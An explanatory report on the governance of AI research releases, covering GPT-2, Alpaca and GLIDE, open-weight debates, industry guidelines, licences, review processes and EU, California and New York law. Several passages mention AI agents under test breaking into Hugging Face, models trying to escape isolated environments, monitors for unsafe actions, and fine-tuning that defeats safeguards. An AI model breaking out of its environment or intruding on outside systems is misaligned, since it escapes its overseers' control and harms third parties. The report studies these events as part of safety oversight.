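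To look for misuse of GPT-2, OpenAI divided possible attackers into three groups: people with little skill, people who could program a spam tool, and well-funded organisations such as state agencies. It watched forums where the first two groups often organise. Some people there discussed misusing the model, mostly after the early press coverage, but they showed little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no working malicious code and few explicit plans. It could not observe the third group, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

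The absence of visible misuse was good news, but it is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm. The public had only the smaller versions for most of that time, and OpenAI published its report alongside the largest one, too early to record how people used it. Adelani and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest version to write fake Amazon and Yelp reviews that people found convincing, which suggests that a model's size is a poor guide to some kinds of harm.

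Others soon caught up. In June Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, wrote about reproducing the largest version, but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. This was six months after OpenAI's announcement and about three months before OpenAI released its own largest version. OpenAI accepted that it could no longer rely on secrecy, since it had already described the method. It had also struggled to learn how far other groups had got, and the value of waiting depended on that.

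The delay still had some value because it gave researchers time to build detection programs and gave OpenAI evidence to replace its first guesses. But the partners needed access to the larger models to do their work, which OpenAI could have given them without a public schedule.

### The harm that people have measured

The evidence of harm is strongest for sexual imagery. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. In another survey, 15% of UK adults said they had seen pornographic deepfakes. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls, and schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on their classmates.

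These figures show that the harm is common, but not which models people used. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a database in which reports of incidents involving AI-generated content have risen sharply since 2021. Such a count also rises when journalists pay more attention, and it misses victims who are too ashamed to come forward. Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts about how common AI-generated child abuse material is in schools, and say it is unclear how common such abuse is overall.

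Kapoor and colleagues found that people had used open models to make "vast amounts" of this imagery over the previous two years, and cited several incidents with identified harm. These findings show that open image models contributed, but not what share of the total they produced, because a picture rarely shows which model made it.

Tracing the harm to a research release is harder still. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion for general use, including commercial use, so it was more than a research release. Other people then fine-tuned it, and some built apps that run the model at the press of a button. Earlier research, including the GLIDE paper's results on guidance, helped make this possible. But the public GLIDE model's weights probably contributed very little, since the model was poor at drawing people and abusers soon had a much better generator.

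A research release can cause harm in two ways. A downloaded model can do harm directly, as GPT-4chan did when Kilcher had it post on a message board. Published knowledge can also help others build a more harmful model years later. This second kind of harm may matter more, but it is nearly impossible to measure, because the same knowledge also goes into harmless products and other researchers might have found it soon anyway.

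### The benefits that people have measured

Openness also helped researchers discover one of these problems. In 2023 they found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. Outsiders could not have searched a private dataset, where similar material might have gone unnoticed.

Research that depends on weights has produced other clear results. Gudibande and colleagues used Alpaca-style models to show that imitation copies a model's style better than its knowledge, and the study of deliberately flawed models would hardly exist without open weights. Researchers who have the weights can also rerun an experiment years later. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them.

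Access has also helped researchers to correct published claims. GROVER's developers had argued for releasing text generators because the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. OpenAI later found that RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 model of the same capacity did. OpenAI also corrected its own August 2019 report that the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 sometimes wrote more credible stories than the largest version. Further work found that the largest was generally better. This second correction did not require a public release, since OpenAI's partners had private access.

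Publishing the weights also saves other people the cost of training. Meta used 3.3 million GPU hours to train the Llama 2 models, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Few universities could spend that on one experiment. But researchers also need the training data for some questions, such as whether a model exaggerates the biases in that data, and most developers of open-weight models keep their data private.

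There is less evidence for defensive uses. GLTR, an early program that highlights words that a language model rates as unlikely, raised untrained people's accuracy at spotting machine-written text from 54% to 72%. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to The SGNL (2026), a newsletter, Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion and began investigating it with open models before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests.

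That is a real use in an emergency, but it doesn't show that a hosted model would have done worse. Closed models help defenders too. Bengio and colleagues mention Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting a software flaw in 2025. Open weights have the particular advantage of letting defenders run the model on their own machines, without sending sensitive data to another company or needing its permission.

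### The dispute over openness

In July 2026 the argument over open weights became political. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and the White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the industry's response to the release. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft later reported more than 270.

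The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models, and keep a few providers from controlling an essential technology. They also think openness can make AI safer, because many independent teams can look for flaws in an open model, while a closed one can fail in ways that outsiders can't see. The companies accept that developers can't control weights once they are released, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'.

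Many of the letter's signatories would profit from wider use of open models. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips to whoever runs them. AI21 Labs, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI all signed, although in 2021 they had withheld the weights of Jurassic-1, Megatron-Turing NLG and the full GLIDE model. Their decision to withhold those weights is consistent with the letter, which does not ask companies to publish every model.

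The letter relies on a comparison with open-source software that is only partly convincing. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can usually fix the code and users can install the update. Researchers may find a flaw in a model without knowing which of its billions of weights to change. Even if the developer publishes a corrected model, an attacker has good reason to keep the old one.

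Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. Anthropic opposes a general ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous abilities "a public good". But Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, although the tests would also apply to its own products.

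The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* goes further and argues that attackers generally have the advantage. This is plausible for biology but less certain for software. Software defenders can search the code first and fix flaws before attackers find them, although a fix protects only those who install it.

A second open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. It concerns AI that automates AI research, not open weights, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it within about a day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). The letter is still relevant to the dispute because, if models improve as fast as the signatories fear, the safety record of GPT-2 and Alpaca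 will be of little use in predicting how safe the next generation will be.

There is also little time to learn from closed models before open ones catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones. Keeping a model closed may therefore work much like GPT-2's staged release, giving defenders some time before others publish something similar.

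Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk can also build up. If each new open model adds 10% to the risk from the models already available, ten releases multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Developers could track this buildup by comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest rivals. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method also doesn't weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

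People who favour openness can reply that the uncertainty also applies to closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Restrictions also do harm, especially to researchers in poorer countries and speakers of languages that large companies neglect. That harm is hard to see because nobody can count the studies and products that restrictions prevented.

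The two sides disagree much less about weak models. Amodei would exempt less capable models from mandatory testing, and Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Alpaca and GLIDE fit that description by today's standards.

Even some developers of open-weight models want more caution with the strongest ones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* jointly for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models. They say misuse of the largest models is likely to come mainly from well-funded groups, because these models need so much hardware. But they recommend that developers of open models act on warning signs at a lower level of ability than developers of hosted models, who can still intervene after release.

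## How does oversight of a research release differ from that of a commercial one?

A company that sells hosted access to a model can monitor how customers use it and revoke their access, while a developer that publishes the weights has to do nearly all its checking beforehand. Partnership on AI nevertheless recommends only about half as many guidelines for a typical research release as for a comparable commercial one. The shorter list is reasonable for a weak model with few users, but hard to justify for a capable one that anyone can download. For both research and commercial releases, the developer usually makes the final decision on whether to release.

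### Jurassic-1 as a product

Jurassic-1 came in two sizes, with 178 billion and 7.5 billion weights. *Jurassic-1*, the company's white paper (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues), describes a close relative of GPT-3 that learned from 300 billion tokens of public text. The main difference was its larger vocabulary, which had about 256,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for GPT-3, and included whole phrases such as "bank accounts". It therefore needed 28% fewer tokens to represent the same English text, which could make it up to 1.4 times faster. The larger model also had fewer but wider layers than GPT-3, which sped up text generation by up to another 23%.

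A commercial release can share knowledge too. The Jurassic-1 white paper gives the model's dimensions and many of its training settings, though it leaves out the engineering problems of training on more than 800 GPUs. AI21 Labs also published the code it used for testing. On ten tests without worked examples, the larger Jurassic-1 model and the largest GPT-3 model both averaged 66.7%. Outsiders could sign up to use Jurassic-1 and repeat such tests, which they could not do with Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA presented as research.

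### Controls on a hosted service

AI21 Labs confirmed in its press release that it used three of the controls that hosting makes possible. Developers had to sign up, and to reduce misuse, the company capped how much text they could generate in the open beta. Customers needed a custom model to serve the public on a large scale, and the company reviewed every application for one by hand.

A cap works well against spammers, who need a lot of text, but not against someone who wants one convincing letter. Manual review may catch a harmful plan, but not a customer who changes the plan after approval. AI21 Labs ran the servers, so it could have shut anyone out, but the press release mentions neither usage rules nor closed accounts. The company left at least some filtering to customers. Lieber and colleagues warned that the model had absorbed biases from its training text, and strongly recommended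 that users filter suspect results or word their prompts carefully.

In 2022 three sellers of language models, AI21 Labs, OpenAI and Cohere, published joint principles for releasing them. According to VentureBeat, the companies recommended that providers prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and work with the people affected. They also said providers should ban unsuitable high-risk uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics, and disclose what they learn about safety and misuse. To enforce their rules, providers could limit the rate of requests, filter content, approve applications before launch and monitor for unusual activity. AI21 Labs had already announced a usage cap and an approval process in 2021.

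Anthropic, Google Cloud and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models supported the principles, but VentureBeat pointed out that nobody could enforce them, even against the companies that signed them. The three companies that wrote the principles based them on experience with APIs and hoped they would help with other kinds of release. But of the enforcement tools, only approving applicants also works for downloaded weights.

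### The Partnership on AI's lists

Partnership on AI offers up to 22 guidelines, depending on how capable the model is and how the developer releases it. Its capability categories include "advanced" models, such as chatbots, image generators and programs that imitate voices, and "frontier" models, which go significantly beyond the current state of the art. Most guidelines contain baseline practices, the suggested minimum, and recommended practices that go further.

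The table compares research releases with restricted API and hosted access, the category that fits Jurassic-1.

| Practice | Advanced model, research release | Advanced model, hosted service | Frontier model, research release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for new kinds of risk | Recommended | Baseline | Baseline |
| Test security before release | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Run internal safety tests | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
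| Test whether fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards | Baseline | Not listed | Not listed |
| Give outside researchers access for safety tests | Not listed | Baseline | Baseline |
| Tell other developers how to use the model safely | Recommended | Baseline | Baseline |
| Set legal terms against harmful use | Research licence recommended | Terms of use are baseline | Research licence is baseline |
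| Monitor the model after release | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Set up incident reporting | Not listed | Baseline | Not listed |
| Plan how to withdraw the model | Not listed | Baseline | Baseline |
| Total number of guidelines | 10 | 19 | 13 |

All 22 guidelines apply to a frontier model behind an API. The three extra ones cover developing the model in cautious steps, writing the safety plan before development begins, and disclosing severe risks to the labour market.

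The advanced research list is stricter than the hosted list in one respect. Partnership on AI wants developers to check before release whether someone could get around the safeguards, for example by fine-tuning the model. This is sensible because a user with the weights can fine-tune them in private. OpenAI ran this kind of test for gpt-oss, but its GLIDE paper doesn't describe one. Oddly, the practice is missing from the frontier research list, where a failure would matter most. The outside tests on that list might cover it if the testers think to include it.

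Monitoring is a baseline practice in all three columns, but it takes different forms. A hosting company can examine actual requests, while developers of an advanced research release can follow public feedback, which includes only the problems people choose to report.

### When published weights count as research

The Partnership on AI's definition of a research release assumes that access is restricted in some way, but developers also use the label for weights that anyone can download. Microsoft released VibeVoice for research, and the Partnership lists imitating voices as an example of an advanced ability. Ten of the Partnership's guidelines applied to VibeVoice if it was a research release, but if it was an open-access release, 19 did, including outside testing, incident reporting and a plan for ending support.

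Partnership on AI's guidelines for open models ask developers to notify regulators and partners of critical incidents, but its list for research releases does not. This matters because Microsoft never described the misuse that led it to withdraw the code. Partnership on AI also tells developers who are unsure about a model's type to choose the more capable one, but it has no similar rule for choosing between release types. Telling them to use the longer list of guidelines would provide one.

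The best argument for lighter duties is that research models usually have fewer users. Suppose a hosted chatbot with a million users has a fault that the company fixes after a month, which adds up to a million user-months of exposure. A downloadable research model with 1,000 users and a similar fault that goes uncorrected for two years adds up to only 24,000. The chatbot's fault causes about 42 times as much exposure.

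With equal numbers of users, however, the downloadable model would produce 24 times as much exposure as the chatbot. These numbers are invented. They are useful for estimating exposure to faults that affect everybody, such as false answers, but much less useful for deliberate misuse, where one user with a cloned voice may do more damage than thousands who are only curious.

Cost is another argument for lighter oversight of research releases. A team of five students cannot afford an independent audit of every experiment, and might stop publishing if audits were required. Researchers would then lose models that are useful mainly because they are public and cheap. But a university group can take on some of the missing duties at very little cost, such as providing an address for reports of misuse and publishing a summary of what it receives.

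The duties could depend more on what the developer can still do after release. A developer who has published weights cannot suspend a user or retire the model, so requiring either would achieve little. Before publishing, the developer can test the model, ask outsiders to attack it and decide not to release it. Those steps deserve more weight for a downloadable model than for a hosted one of the same ability. Tse and colleagues similarly advised developers of open-weight models to act on earlier warning signs.

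Partnership on AI provides no list for frontier models with open weights, and instead advises developers to begin with staged or restricted access. A developer should not be able to avoid that advice by calling the same download a research release.

### What licences forbid

A research-only licence lets people study a model but not sell it or build a product on it. A responsible-use licence usually allows commercial use but forbids a list of harmful applications. For example, the licence for BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022, forbids using the model to harass people, spread falsehoods in order to harm someone, or give medical advice, among other things.

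Licences that bar commercial use and licences that bar harmful use address different problems. Alpaca's Creative Commons licence would stop a company from selling a harmless recipe assistant, but would not by itself stop an unpaid troll from using the model to write abuse. Partnership on AI recommends a broader research licence, one "prohibiting harmful applications". For advanced open-weight models, a responsible AI licence is a baseline practice.

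A prohibition in a model card does not replace a restriction in the license. In its model card for VibeVoice, Microsoft prohibited cloning a voice without consent, but it released the files under the MIT License, which contains no restrictions on use. Honest users could learn from the card what Microsoft expected, but the company would probably have had difficulty enforcing the prohibition in court.

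Licence terms can pass to fine-tuned versions, as LLaMA's did to Alpaca. Anyone who distributes such a version needs the original developer's permission and must accept its conditions. BLOOM's licence requires people who share a modified version to impose the same restrictions on their own users. It also defines models distilled from BLOOM's output as derivatives, which raises the same legal doubts as OpenAI's ban on training competing models.

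The terms can get lost as people republish a model. If each person has a 90% chance of including them, the chance that they are still included after five rounds of copying is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they are lost, the restrictions may still apply legally, but the next user may not know about them.

The evidence on whether users comply with licence terms comes mostly from individual cases. LLaMA's licence probably deterred some companies, but Meta's ban on military use did not stop the researchers who built ChatBIT. Nobody seems to have counted how many users follow such terms, and a count would be difficult because companies that read a licence and choose a different model leave no record, nor do people who break the licence on a private computer.

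To enforce a licence, the developer has to discover the violation, identify the user and find a court with power over them. That can work against a large company but rarely works against an anonymous fraudster. A company that hosts the model can put the same prohibitions in its terms of use and enforce them by closing the user's account.

Partnership on AI suggests that developers of open-weight models decide in advance when they would stop hosting a model or change its licence to limit further use. But a new licence may not bind people who already have the model. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for anyone who follows their terms, so Stanford could stop offering Alpaca but could not withdraw permission from people who had already downloaded it.

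### University review

University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in research. A team that trains and publishes a model using public text may have no participants. Under US federal rules, the boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks. Harm that strangers might do with a published model therefore falls largely outside the boards' job.

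GPT-4chan illustrates the limits of ethics review. If Kilcher had carried out the project at an American university, an ethics board would have had good reason to examine the bots, because they talked to people who didn't know they were part of an experiment. It would probably have had much less reason to examine the publication of the weights.

Stanford also has an Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel considers a project's possible harm to society. But the panel reviews proposals for research funding, usually before the researchers have a model to publish. By the time they do, the project and the model's abilities may have changed.

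### The 2022 proposal for a review board

In May 2022, ten months before Alpaca, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, argued that developers should not set their release policies alone. One careless release could harm everyone, and each developer was repeating lessons that others had already learned. The four Stanford scholars proposed a board with members from universities, companies and civil society:

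1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most important.
2. A researcher sends in a proposal of two or three pages that explains the study, the access it needs and how the researcher would manage the risks.
3. At least three reviewers, including the developer, assess the proposal and can put questions to the researcher.
4. The board recommends approval, rejection or delay.
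5. The developer makes the final decision and, if it approves, provides the access.

The developer could overrule the board, but the public would know. Liang and colleagues expected the discussion to change some developers' minds and shared norms to emerge from many separate decisions. Deciding whether one researcher should get one type of access to one model is easier than setting a general policy on openness.

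They also proposed widening access in stages, first to trusted colleagues, then to approved applicants and finally to the public. Before each stage, the developer would allow time for study and check that the model met a safety standard. They counted a paper as a form of release because a detailed one might let a wealthy group rebuild the model, though they noted that a paper alone is rarely enough in practice.

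The board does not seem to have been set up. Workload would have been one difficulty. If 3,000 researchers had applied for a popular model and each proposal had needed three two-hour reviews, the total would have been 18,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for ten people. The board would also have been poorly suited to a release like Alpaca's, because anyone can use a recipe on a public website without applying. It could have advised Stanford on whether to publish, but that would have required the general judgement that case-by-case review was meant to avoid.

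### Review inside companies

Companies have more formal procedures than most university groups, at least for their strongest models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the first judgement to a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders. The group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If a model reaches the "High" level of dangerous ability, OpenAI must reduce the risks sufficiently before deployment. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

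The board committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that watches OpenAI's non-profit side, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested a delay of models and had asked for more information on many other occasions. The campaigners call this limited evidence that the non-profit is trying to do its oversight job, which seems fair. The two requests show that the committee can object, but not whether it does so often enough.

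A release procedure also works only if people follow it. Microsoft had a board that approved new models, but the WizardLM-2 team published its model without the required test. A small research team can therefore escape review even at one of the world's largest companies.

In November 2026 OpenAI described a stricter process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes what happens at each stage:

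- During research, OpenAI keeps the model off the live internet and monitors all its activity. Teams of its models try to break out of the isolated environment to test whether it holds.
- Before employees use the model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions.
- Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and studies the alerts from employees' use. Outside parties also test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

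The process resembles the stages that Liang and colleagues proposed, except that the company runs the reviews itself. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The rule matters because a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. For closed frontier models, Partnership on AI makes internal and external red-teaming a baseline practice but has no guideline on incident reporting. That omission made sense when an unreleased model could do little outside the laboratory, but it makes much less sense now that agents can find a way onto the internet.

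OpenAI wants the checks to start even earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

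These procedures go further than OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements and which covers internal models only in some cases. But the procedures apply to OpenAI's most capable models. The people who build a small experimental model at a company or university may still be the ones who decide to release it.

### Access to closed models for outside researchers

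A company can let researchers study a commercial model without publishing the weights. The simplest way is to give them the same API access as any other customer, which is how Lieber and colleagues compared GPT-3 with Jurassic-1. Like EleutherAI, they had to infer the sizes of OpenAI's models from test results. Their results for GPT-3 also differed slightly from OpenAI's published ones. They suspected that the tests were worded slightly differently or that the API used slightly different models from those in OpenAI's paper, but they couldn't tell which.

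Researchers can get closer access to models through special programmes. AI21 Labs invited people who worked on AI ethics and safety to write to it about collaborating, and in December 2024 OpenAI (2025) asked safety researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models. Early access lets researchers report a fault while the company can still delay the release. Liang and colleagues described two further options. The developer can run an experiment on a researcher's behalf, which gives it the most control but is slow and unsuitable for interactive work, or it can let researchers work directly with the weights on the developer's computers.

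OpenAI began a more ambitious programme on 16 November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include a secure place to work on site, a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publishing the findings.

Critics were disappointed because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors have narrow assignments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has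 not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

That last restriction is a serious weakness. Employees can tell an assessor where to look, and someone with bad news may not want the company to know about the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that there are no standards yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, but it is also choosing what its assessors can see.

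Outside assessors have still told the public things it would not otherwise have known. NPR mentions a recent METR report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, which alarmed some people in the field. Researchers with a model's weights can repeat an experiment without permission, but they need access to the company itself to examine how it uses its unreleased models or whether its monitors work.

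## What does the law require of a research release?

Laws written for AI impose few duties on those who publish most research releases, because these laws mainly regulate models that took a great deal of computation to train. A small fine-tuned model like Alpaca falls far below every computation threshold. In the European Union, a company that publishes the weights of a larger model has duties, and a research-only licence can add to them. The new laws in California and New York apply only to models far larger than a university is likely to train.

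### The EU's exclusions for research

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has two exclusions for research. According to its preamble, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the act does not cover models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. A separate paragraph, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, also excludes research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

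A team that trains a model to test a theory and keeps it in the laboratory easily meets the condition that the model's sole purpose be research. That condition is harder to meet once strangers can download the weights, since some of them will want the model for other things. Using a product for research does not exempt it, so a commercial chatbot stays under the act even when a chemist uses it in an experiment.

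*Article 2*, which contains these exclusions, has changed since the 2024 version. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it. The changes most relevant to research are wider scope for testing high-risk systems in the real world and a new ban that affects image generators.

### When publishing weights puts a model on the market

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the act. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples include uploading a model to a public repository, opening an API and copying the model onto a customer's computers. The developer, not the hosting site, is responsible for an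 uploaded model. The act also covers developers outside the EU.

A university can argue that sharing an experiment is not commercial activity. A company would find that harder to argue, because free weights can attract customers to its other products. The guidelines draw no exact line and leave the question to be decided case by case. They are also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

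These rules apply to models, not to papers or training recipes. Stanford could publish Alpaca's code and training examples today without placing a model on the market, although copyright and other laws would still apply. The demo, by contrast, let the public use the model itself.

### The EU's compute thresholds

Most of the act's duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission's rough test is whether training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language, or pictures or video from text. A model above that threshold is still not general-purpose if it does only one narrow task, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took fewer operations.

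The guidelines estimate computation from hardware with this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of GPUs, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of each GPU and U the share of that speed it reaches. NVIDIA's H100 GPU, introduced in 2022, can do 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% of that speed, 10²³ operations take about 56,000 GPU-hours. A laboratory with eight H100s would need more than nine months, but one with 1,000 would need less than two and a half days, so a well-funded university could cross this threshold.

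The Commission changed the threshold after a public consultation. Several models in its earlier list of examples were below 10²³ operations, and it decided they were unrepresentative because academic groups or research non-profits had trained them purely for research. This suggests the Commission has little interest in regulating small university models, but the decision does not legally exempt universities.

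The developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market has to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies the information they need to build the model into their products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere

The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause large-scale harm. Its developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million,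 whichever is higher.

### Alpaca and Megatron-Turing NLG under today's rules

Both models predate the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, but they show how the thresholds work. Alpaca was a modified version of LLaMA. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

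1. Stanford used eight A100 GPUs for three hours. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations per second, so the fine-tuning took at most 8 × 10,800 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴, or 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The count based on tokens gives an even lower limit of 3.4 × 10¹⁸.
2. Meta trained the smallest LLaMA, with 6.7 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that took about 4 × 10²² operations.
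3. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10²². Alpaca's fine-tuning used less than 0.1% of LLaMA's computation and would have had to be about 500 times larger to reach the threshold.

Stanford would therefore have had no duties as a modifier. At Alpaca's price of under $100 per run, 500 times as much training would have cost up to $50,000. Some laboratories could afford that, but it is far more than ordinary fine-tuning costs. The smallest LLaMA was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, so it probably wouldn't count as a general-purpose model. Meta's two largest LLaMA models would, since they had more weights and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

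If a modifier cannot know or estimate how much computation the original model took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it.

Megatron-Turing NLG took 8.6 × 10²³ operations to train and generated text, so it would count as a general-purpose model. It used less than a tenth of the computation at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Microsoft and NVIDIA would still have had no duties when they announced it, because they gave outsiders no access. But a private model can still be covered by the rules, because the Commission also considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service it provides to others.

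### Why a research-only licence can bring more duties

Under the AI Act, developers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to write technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on their models, or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The developer can't charge for the model, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. The guidelines list "non-commercial or research-only use" among the restrictions that disqualify a licence. The table applies the licence condition to releases described earlier, though some are too small or too specialised to need the exemption.

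| Release | Main restriction | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Approved researchers only, no commercial use | No |
| Alpaca | No commercial use | No |
| Llama 2 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission | No |
| BLOOM | A list of harmful uses | Possibly, if the limits are proportionate and meant for safety |
| VibeVoice | None on use | Yes |

Suppose a US company publishes a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. Under an open-source licence, it needs only the copyright policy and the training summary. If it chooses a more cautious licence that forbids commercial use, it must also prepare both sets of documents and appoint an EU representative.

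The rule makes more sense as a reward for openness than as a safety measure. The EU wants to encourage models that others can build businesses on, and a research-only licence prevents that. The extra duties are mostly paperwork, so few companies will probably choose a looser licence to avoid them.

A research-only licence could also help a developer argue that its model exists solely for scientific research, in which case the act would not apply. A university that shares weights with other laboratories has a fair chance of winning that argument. A company that puts the same weights on a public website has a weaker case, since it knows others can use them for anything.

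### The new ban on abusive image generators

In July 2026, the EU added a ban that prohibits developers from marketing AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such material if they lack reasonable safeguards. The act exempts some open-source AI systems, but that exemption does not cover prohibited practices, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy.

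The preamble lists cleaning the training data as one possible safeguard, as OpenAI did for GLIDE. Developers must plan for foreseeable ways around their safeguards that don't require "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether fine-tuning a model on a few pictures would count as significant. If people get around the safeguards, the developer has to respond, but the EU takes into account whether the developer released the system openly.

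The ban applies to systems, which usually combine a model with an interface and other software. Someone who publishes only weights may not be covered, but someone who turns them into a "nudify" app clearly is. Businesses and other professional users also break the rule if they deliberately use a system to make such images. The act's duties for users do not cover purely personal use, although such use may still break criminal law.

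### California's and New York's laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and more than 100 times the number used to train Megatron-Turing NLG. 1,000 H100s running at half speed would need over six years to perform that many operations, by the European Commission's formula. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same threshold.

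Under both laws, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to someone else to use, change, copy or combine with other software. Publishing weights therefore counts as deployment, even for research. There is an exception for giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it. A safety group that tests a model before release would normally fit this exception. The companies that received Claude Mythos Preview to repair their own software probably would not, because they were using the model for their own work.

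Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a model, with seven items such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. They also need a public safety framework, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Neither law requires a developer to get approval before a release.

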